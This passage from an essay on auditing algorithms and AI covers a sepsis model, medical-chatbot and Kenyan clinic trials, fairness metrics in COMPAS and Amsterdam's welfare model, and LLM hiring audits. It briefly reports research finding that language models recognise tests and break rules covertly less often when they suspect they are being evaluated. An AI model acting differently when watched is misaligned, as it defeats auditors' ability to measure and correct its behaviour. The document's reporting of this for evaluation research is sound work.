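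This is a good reason to distrust a claim that a product is fair wherever people use it, but a weaker reason to stop testing products. A face classifier that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women is a bad component for almost any institution, and an auditor can discover those errors without visiting one. Selbst and colleagues accept technical work, but recommend that researchers include at least one social element, such as the judges, in the system they study. An auditor could do this by comparing the court's decisions before and after it adopted the score.

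### Whether an audit can conclude "do not use"

Some critics worry that an audit will make a bad system look respectable. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) warns that without clear standards, outsiders struggle to verify claims that a product has been audited, and that such claims may make bias and harm worse. A company might advertise its hiring software as "audited" when the auditor had examined only one version for one kind of bias. In O'Neill's terms, the label would increase trust without making the product more trustworthy. Raji and colleagues say their own audit procedure could become an exercise in managing a company's reputation.

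Supporters of auditing reply that an audit can also end with a recommendation to abandon the product, as it may in the child protection example. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) offers questions to help a team decide whether its predictive task is legitimate. Wang and colleagues list 27 questions for developers to answer before they deploy a system. An auditor could ask these questions at the scoping stage, and much of the dispute would then take place within the audit. The two sides can work together, since Raji, Wang and Wang's three co-authors on "Against Predictive Optimization" all contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

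They still differ over what should happen when the evidence is missing. An ordinary auditor may report finding no evidence of harm, and the company can then launch. Wang and colleagues would treat the system as illegitimate until its developer had answered their objections. *Frontier AI Auditing* moves partway towards this position by advising auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. The stricter rule seems right for decisions about jail or child custody, where people cannot choose another provider and mistakes do great damage. It would be excessive for a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday, and Wang and colleagues agree that such a system needs much less justification.

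An auditor can recommend against using a system only if the audit's instructions allow it. Someone hired only to compare error rates between groups has no opportunity to ask whether a court should be predicting arrests at all. An internal team can ask, but the managers who commissioned the product usually decide whether to cancel it.

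## Do test results predict results in use?

A hospital or bank choosing an AI system usually has little evidence beyond test scores, because field trials are slow and rare. In the abdominal pain trial, the scores were a poor guide. A program that was right only 64% of the time was part of a package that reduced admissions. Some systems also score well but disappoint the people who buy them.

### Epic's sepsis model

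Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Epic Systems sells a model that warns staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

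The counts look worse than the AUC. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which supported the research, gives them in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It caught the other 843, but it raised alerts on about 6,900 stays, so 88% of the flagged stays were false alarms. The NHLBI describes the model as "63% effective", which confuses the AUC with the share of cases caught, which was 33%.

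Most of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified were getting prompt treatment anyway. An alarm is meant to help those who aren't, and according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, so it could score well without giving them new information. Singh thinks this definition was not the one that matters to hospitals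 or patients, but he does not think Epic's calculations were wrong.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so this input revealed part of the answer. Statisticians call this leakage. It inflates test scores because the test includes information that would not be available while a warning could still help.

A third possible cause is a change of population. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, then sold it to hundreds of hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers have measured AUCs for the model from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figures where in that range its own AUC would fall. Amsterdam also got unexpected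 results when it piloted its welfare model on live applications.

### A better model, and what its score still leaves out

Epic released a second version in 2022, which it adjusts to each customer's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. At each one they set the alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

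| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were a fair guide to how well the model would rank patients. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site. This suggests that a better definition of the task and some local adjustment can close much of the gap between test results and results in use.

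The AUC is a poor guide to what staff will experience, though. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because far fewer of its patients had sepsis. Thresholds also transfer poorly between sites. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

The AUC also depends on what researchers count as a case. Michigan's 0.82 treats each hospital stay as one case. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score correctly signalled sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC fell to 0.75, and staff would have had to check 69 patients to find one who developed it in that time. Both figures leave out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that developed in the patient's first hour, before a blood count was available. The study measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the alerts helped anybody survive.

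### Leaked questions and recognised tests

LLMs are prone to another form of leakage, called contamination. Developers train them on text from the web, which includes many test questions and their answers, so a model may have seen the questions before it is tested. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues checked for this by writing more than a thousand new problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some models' accuracy was as much as 8% lower on the new problems, which is evidence of contamination. The leading models of the time showed little sign of it, so contamination did not explain their ability.

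An auditor can avoid contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private. But anyone who tests a model through its developer's online service has to send the questions to the developer.

Fresh questions do not help if the model recognises that it is taking a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but an LLM can pick up the signs of a test without anybody intending it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes tests in which models could secretly break rules. It reports that the models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test, and that this awareness made covert rule-breaking less likely. The rate of rule-breaking that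 an auditor measures in such a test may therefore be lower than the rate in ordinary use, and running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

### Medical advice from chatbots

Even a clean test of a model leaves out the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this omission matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best course of action, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

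The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they were the patient, choose what to do and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the LLMs the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the LLM users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

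The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16 of them. In nine of those, the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The LLMs were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

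More information was lost between the LLMs' suggestions and people's final answers. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the LLMs' suggestions at random.

Tests without human users would have given little warning of how poorly people did with the LLMs. Bean and colleagues tested the LLMs on 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases an LLM answered more than 80% of the questions on a scenario's conditions correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which a second LLM played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real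 people did.

Simulated patients would still be useful if they struggled with the same scenarios as real people, but the match was weak at best. For naming conditions, a scenario's difficulty for simulated patients was unrelated to its difficulty for real ones. For choosing an action, a scenario that was 10 percentage points easier for simulated patients was only 2 to 3 points easier for real ones. Ten scenarios per LLM are too few to measure this precisely, but a simulation good enough to replace people should have matched them much more closely.

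However, the participants were not ill. They were paid £2.25 to work from a written description, and somebody with a real headache might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to describe it well. Because the study was a laboratory test with users, it shows that digital tests predict laboratory results poorly, but it does not show what would happen at home. Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which professionals had similar trouble. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone did better than the radiologists did in either case.

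### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed real patients in a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by Penda Health, a private company. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without an LLM, GPT-4o, built into the clinics' records software. The LLM read the officers' notes during the consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

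The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. Research assistants called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Doctors who did not know which group a patient was in then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the LLM group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08, which slightly favours working without the LLM. Adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers changed it to 0.77, which favours the LLM.

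The paper does not explain why the two figures point in opposite directions, but its table of patients suggests a reason. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the LLM group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the LLM group, the crude figures would make the LLM look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

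| | With LLM | Without LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 84 of 2,800 (3%) | 48 of 1,200 (4%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

At each clinic, failures are a quarter less common with the LLM. They are more common overall because most of the LLM group went to clinic A, where more treatments fail with or without the LLM. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and comparing patients within each clinic avoids it. A few busy clinical officers with many failures could have distorted the crude figures in the same way. Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is likely but not certain. Their estimates favoured the LLM at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards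 the average.

The adjusted figure is the better one, but it does not show that the LLM worked. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The LLM did improve the notes. Independent doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the LLM. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice with a red signal and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of those cases, which may be one reason good advice did so little for patients.

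An earlier study of an almost identical tool at the same company had reported more promising results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had it reviewed the written records of 5,666 visits, and found that those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, the reviewers could have found fewer errors even where care had not improved. They also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped to analyse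 it.

The two studies are compatible. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors, the failure rate would fall from 2% to about 1.7%. A trial with Agweyu's allowance for clustering would need roughly 130,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%.

Korom and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% less common with it, which could have been chance. Penda then sped up the software, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how often they left red signals unresolved. The 13% reduction came after these changes. The LLM was GPT-4o throughout, so no benchmark score for the model could have predicted the difference.

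Developers have since replaced all the LLMs in these medical studies with much more capable ones. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and GPT-4o was two years old when *Nature Medicine* accepted the Kenyan paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to reason better. Better reasoning should improve the advice, but it would not by itself make patients mention every symptom or clinicians act on a red signal. Only trials with newer models can show how much of the gap remains.

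### Breast screening

AI has done better in a narrower role. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and one or two radiologists read it depending on that score. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

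The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not increase the rate by more than 20%, and they did, since the top of the interval is an 18% increase. They did not show that AI reduced the rate. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but the difference was 82 cancers against 93, which could easily be chance. The university also reported a more impressive result, that radiologists had 44% less screen reading to do.

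Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 73.8% in the control group and 80.5% in the AI group. These percentages and the numbers of interval cancers imply that screening found about 262 cancers in the control group and 338 in the AI group, which fits the 29% increase the university reports. The higher sensitivity therefore came much more from finding 76 more cancers at screening than from having 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms. Finding the others early may have saved lives, but it would take longer follow-up to tell.

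The setting probably helped. The software receives a standard image, so nobody has to remember to report symptoms, and its advice goes to a specialist who was going to look at the same image anyway. With a chatbot, a member of the public has to describe the problem and then decide what to do.

### Programmers' output

Researchers who study real use still have to choose an outcome, and in programming that choice can decide the verdict. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier:

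| Outcome | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases of finished software | +30% |

A company that counted lines of code would think AI had transformed its business, but the gain in releases would be much smaller, though still useful, and customers might not notice any improvement. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. They attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code and decide what is ready to release.

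Comparing 180% with 30% is a little unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article, that the researchers did not estimate releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is the figure to compare with 30%. The study was also not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt AI just as they start ambitious work. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their earlier activity and checking that non-AI tools did not produce the same effect.

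Managers can make the problem worse by rewarding the measure itself. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer per month. But the firm judged compliance by counting the pull requests that reviewers accepted, so developers had a reason to submit more whether or not the product improved.

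Randomised trials have given different results, which changed as the tools did. In the first trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). Developers no longer used those tools by 2026, so the 19% figure was out of date. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up, but it cannot tell by how much, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may be those that benefit most.

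### Measuring the gap itself

Buyers still have no way to work out how far a system's results in use will differ from its test score. To make this possible, researchers would need both laboratory and field results for the same systems, probably several dozen. Before each field trial, they would record the system's test scores and the features that might matter, such as whether the test and the trial defined success the same way, how common the condition was in each place, and whether a specialist or a member of the public would supply the information. They could then build a model to predict the gap and check it on systems that were not used to build it. If the model worked, a regulator could accept laboratory results for the kinds of system where the gap is small and predictable, and require field trials for the rest.

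The collection would have to include some systems with mediocre scores. Hospitals have little reason to run trials of these, but if they test only high-scoring systems, the scores will vary too little to show how well they predict results in use. Developers would also have to let researchers publish the failures.

A cheaper step would be to repeat one study with each new generation of models, keeping everything else the same, to see whether higher test scores bring better results for users. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total, a small sum for a company that wants to offer medical advice to the public. Each round would need new scenarios of similar difficulty, since the models may have trained on the old ones.

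## Which measure of fairness should an audit use?

An average from a laboratory test or a field trial can hide large differences between groups. An auditor has to decide what to compare across groups, and that decision can determine whether the system is judged fair. Several measures that sound reasonable conflict, and better engineering can only partly resolve the conflict.

### The dispute over COMPAS

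The conflict became widely known in 2016 through COMPAS, the reoffending score that US courts use. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and its maker, Northpointe, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 people, which produce the rates below. A "flag" here means a medium or high score:

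| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a flag | 59% | 35% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score.

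Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, reanalysed the data and rejected this conclusion in *Response to ProPublica*. It pointed out that flags were right about as often for Black defendants as for white defendants, so a judge had no reason to take a flag less seriously because the defendant was Black.

The two sides largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about whose question mattered. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be flagged anyway, which is the false positive rate, while a judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right.

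Faults in the data do not explain the disagreement. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the two-year dataset. This inflated the base rates and the share of flagged people who reoffended. It did not affect the false positive and false negative rates in the same way, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

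### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that Northpointe could not have met both sides' measures of fairness. The proof uses only the counts in a confusion matrix.

Suppose that a group has N people and that a share p of them, the base rate, truly have the property in question. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of these people whom the system misses, so it correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.7, for instance, there are three wrong flags for every seven right ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people without the property gives the false positive rate (FPR):

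FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the property | 500 | 250 |
| Right flags | 350 | 175 |
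| Wrong flags | 150 | 75 |
| People without the property | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

The system could lower group A's false positive rate to 10% and keep the same PPV, but only by flagging far fewer people. It would then flag 50 people wrongly and about 117 correctly, and miss 77% of the true cases in group A, compared with 30% in group B.

By the same formula, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points in the COMPAS gap. If its PPV and FNR for Black defendants had been the same as for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. But the base rates measure arrests, so part of the difference between them may come from policing.

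All three rates can still be equal in two cases. Either the base rates are equal, or prediction is perfect, so that the PPV is 1 and nobody in either group is wrongly flagged. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a similar result for scores that must be calibrated in each group, with the same average score in both groups for people without the property and the same average score in both groups for people with it. These conditions can all hold only in the same two cases, and can nearly hold only when one of those cases nearly applies. So the conflict is mild when base rates are close. With base rates of 21% and 20% in the example above, the false positive rates would be 8.0% and 7.5%, a difference few people would object to.

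### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam knew about these conflicts when it built Smart Check, the explainable boosting machine that it tried on welfare applications. Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, to decide which applications an investigator should examine. An investigator could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city gave its code and aggregate results to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, which calculated four measures for the original model:

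| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a flag | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags as a share of all flags) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share (wrong flags as a share of all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that the model's flags were more often wrong for them.

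The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That aim is understandable, but an equal share can still leave honest applicants in one group more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in another. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, the false positive rate would have been about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch ones.

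To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applicants who had not needed investigating, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, and the gap in false positive share almost vanished. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people.

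Lighthouse Reports overstates such trade-offs when it describes them as mathematically guaranteed and compares them to a game of whack-a-mole. When base rates differ, no imperfect model can satisfy every measure, but a more accurate model can narrow the gaps between groups in both false positive rates and false discovery rates. Reweighting can move errors from one group to another without reducing their number.

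In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had designed it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. In November the city announced that it was ending the trial. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

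Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city deserves credit for measuring the bias of the process it wanted to replace, which few organisations do, but the results gave it no clear reason to regard the old process as fairer. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still contains the claim that it treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The tests before the pilot had suggested this.

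### Why the bias may have reversed

Chance is one possible explanation for the difference between men and women. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. If wrong flags were more common in both groups and the women's rate were still 22% higher, chance would be a less likely explanation.

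The training data also differed from real applications. More than half of its past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was therefore too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the errors moved from one group to the other.

Reweighting might explain that. The weights removed the gap in one set of applications but could overcorrect in another with a different mix of people. This explanation fits the result for nationality better than the result for sex, because the city did not reweight by sex.

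The investigators' judgement may also have affected the results, since the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If investigators were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals, flags on those groups would look wrong more often, whether a caseworker or a model had raised them. But the experts who checked the model's flags before the pilot had found the opposite pattern, so this explanation holds only if the investigators' standards changed.

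Overcorrection combined with chance seems the most plausible explanation for the nationality result, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm this. The baseline is also uncertain, because when the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and the figures for the reweighted model did not quite match those in the city's bias report. To separate the causes, the city could have run both versions of the model on the same new applications and had investigators check every application without seeing the scores.

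### What an auditor needs to measure a gap

An auditor first needs to know which group each person belongs to. Smart Check did not use sex or nationality as inputs, but the city could find the gaps only because it had these details on file.

Measures also differ in which true outcomes the auditor needs to know. Comparing how often a system flags each group requires none. The false discovery rate and Amsterdam's false positive share require outcomes only for the people the system flags. The false positive and false negative rates also require outcomes for the people it doesn't flag, which organisations often have no reason to collect. A welfare office, for example, does not usually investigate an application that looks fine. A lender has the opposite gap, since it lacks outcomes for the people it refused. Courts have a similar problem with defendants they keep in jail, who have little opportunity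 to reoffend.

Missing outcomes affect some measures more than others. Suppose a welfare office flags 100 of 1,000 applicants and finds that 60 flags are right and 40 are wrong. If none of the other 900 applications has a serious error, the false positive rate is 40 out of 940, or 4.3%, and the false negative rate is zero. If 90 of them do, the false positive rate is still only 4.7%, but the false negative rate rises to 60%. The office could estimate the false negative rate by investigating a random sample of the applications without a flag. If 20 out of 200 had serious errors, the rate would probably lie between 47% and 68%. The applicants in the sample would be investigated without any particular reason to suspect them, so the office should make the investigation as light as possible.

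Finally, the auditor needs enough people. Suppose the true false positive rates are 20% in one group and 25% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people required in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75)/0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. All 1,090 people must lack the property, whether or not the system flagged them. If half of all applicants lack it, the auditor needs about 2,180 applicants per group. Amsterdam's pilot had fewer than 1,600 across both groups. To detect a difference half as large, between 20% and 22.5%, an auditor would need about 4,200 people without the property in each group.

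False negative rates are harder to compare when true cases are rare. If 7% of applicants are true cases, finding 1,090 of them in each group takes about 15,600 applicants per group. An auditor who also checks combinations of groups needs even more applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned the city that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. He was right in principle, but a city of Amsterdam's size may never receive enough applications to check.

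### Audits of language models in hiring

Employers who use LLMs to screen résumés rarely know which of the people they rejected would have done the job well. Researchers therefore use a method that economists have long used to test human employers. They submit pairs of applications that are identical except for names that suggest different races or sexes. Since the qualifications are the same, both applications should get the same answer, and researchers can check this without knowing how well either applicant would have done the job.

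Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 LLMs 24,024 such pairs, for entry-level jobs from real advertisements. The LLM had to answer yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. That is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White applicants, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men. The study is good evidence about the later models, but with only one model from 2023, it is weak evidence of a general change between generations.

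Gaps between groups can be larger when the request is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and found little bias in simple tests. When they added a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. Gaps also appeared when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college. This gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representations of race, which they had located using separate data. That suggests the models had inferred race from the college.

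Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and chose their main test before collecting the data. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. The models rated Black applicants higher, but by less than 0.05 on a five-point scale. Being first in the list improved a candidate's ranking at least as much as any demographic effect changed it.

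This does not refute the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks reported, because Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and used short, plain prompts without company details. Either difference might explain the result. They also used only 12 basic profiles in each of the three fields, so they may have missed gaps in particular occupations.

The study is more useful as a warning about audit methods. When the researchers showed a model the same application under four different names, it ranked all four equally every time. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so these ties are not evidence about racial bias. When the researchers asked the models what such requests were for, without suggesting answers, the models identified 89% of them as tests of bias. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, the models identified only 2%.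 The researchers also tested their method by adding artificial gaps to some of the data. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. An auditor who reports no bias should also report how large a gap the audit could have missed.

Some recent studies found disadvantages for women and minorities. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five older LLMs to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the gap was $899 a year.

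But the versions differed in wording as well as names. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager", and an employer could reasonably pay those two differently. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues separated the wording from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, and where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. The effect of the name, title and pronouns is better evidence of sex bias than the main result, but it is weaker.

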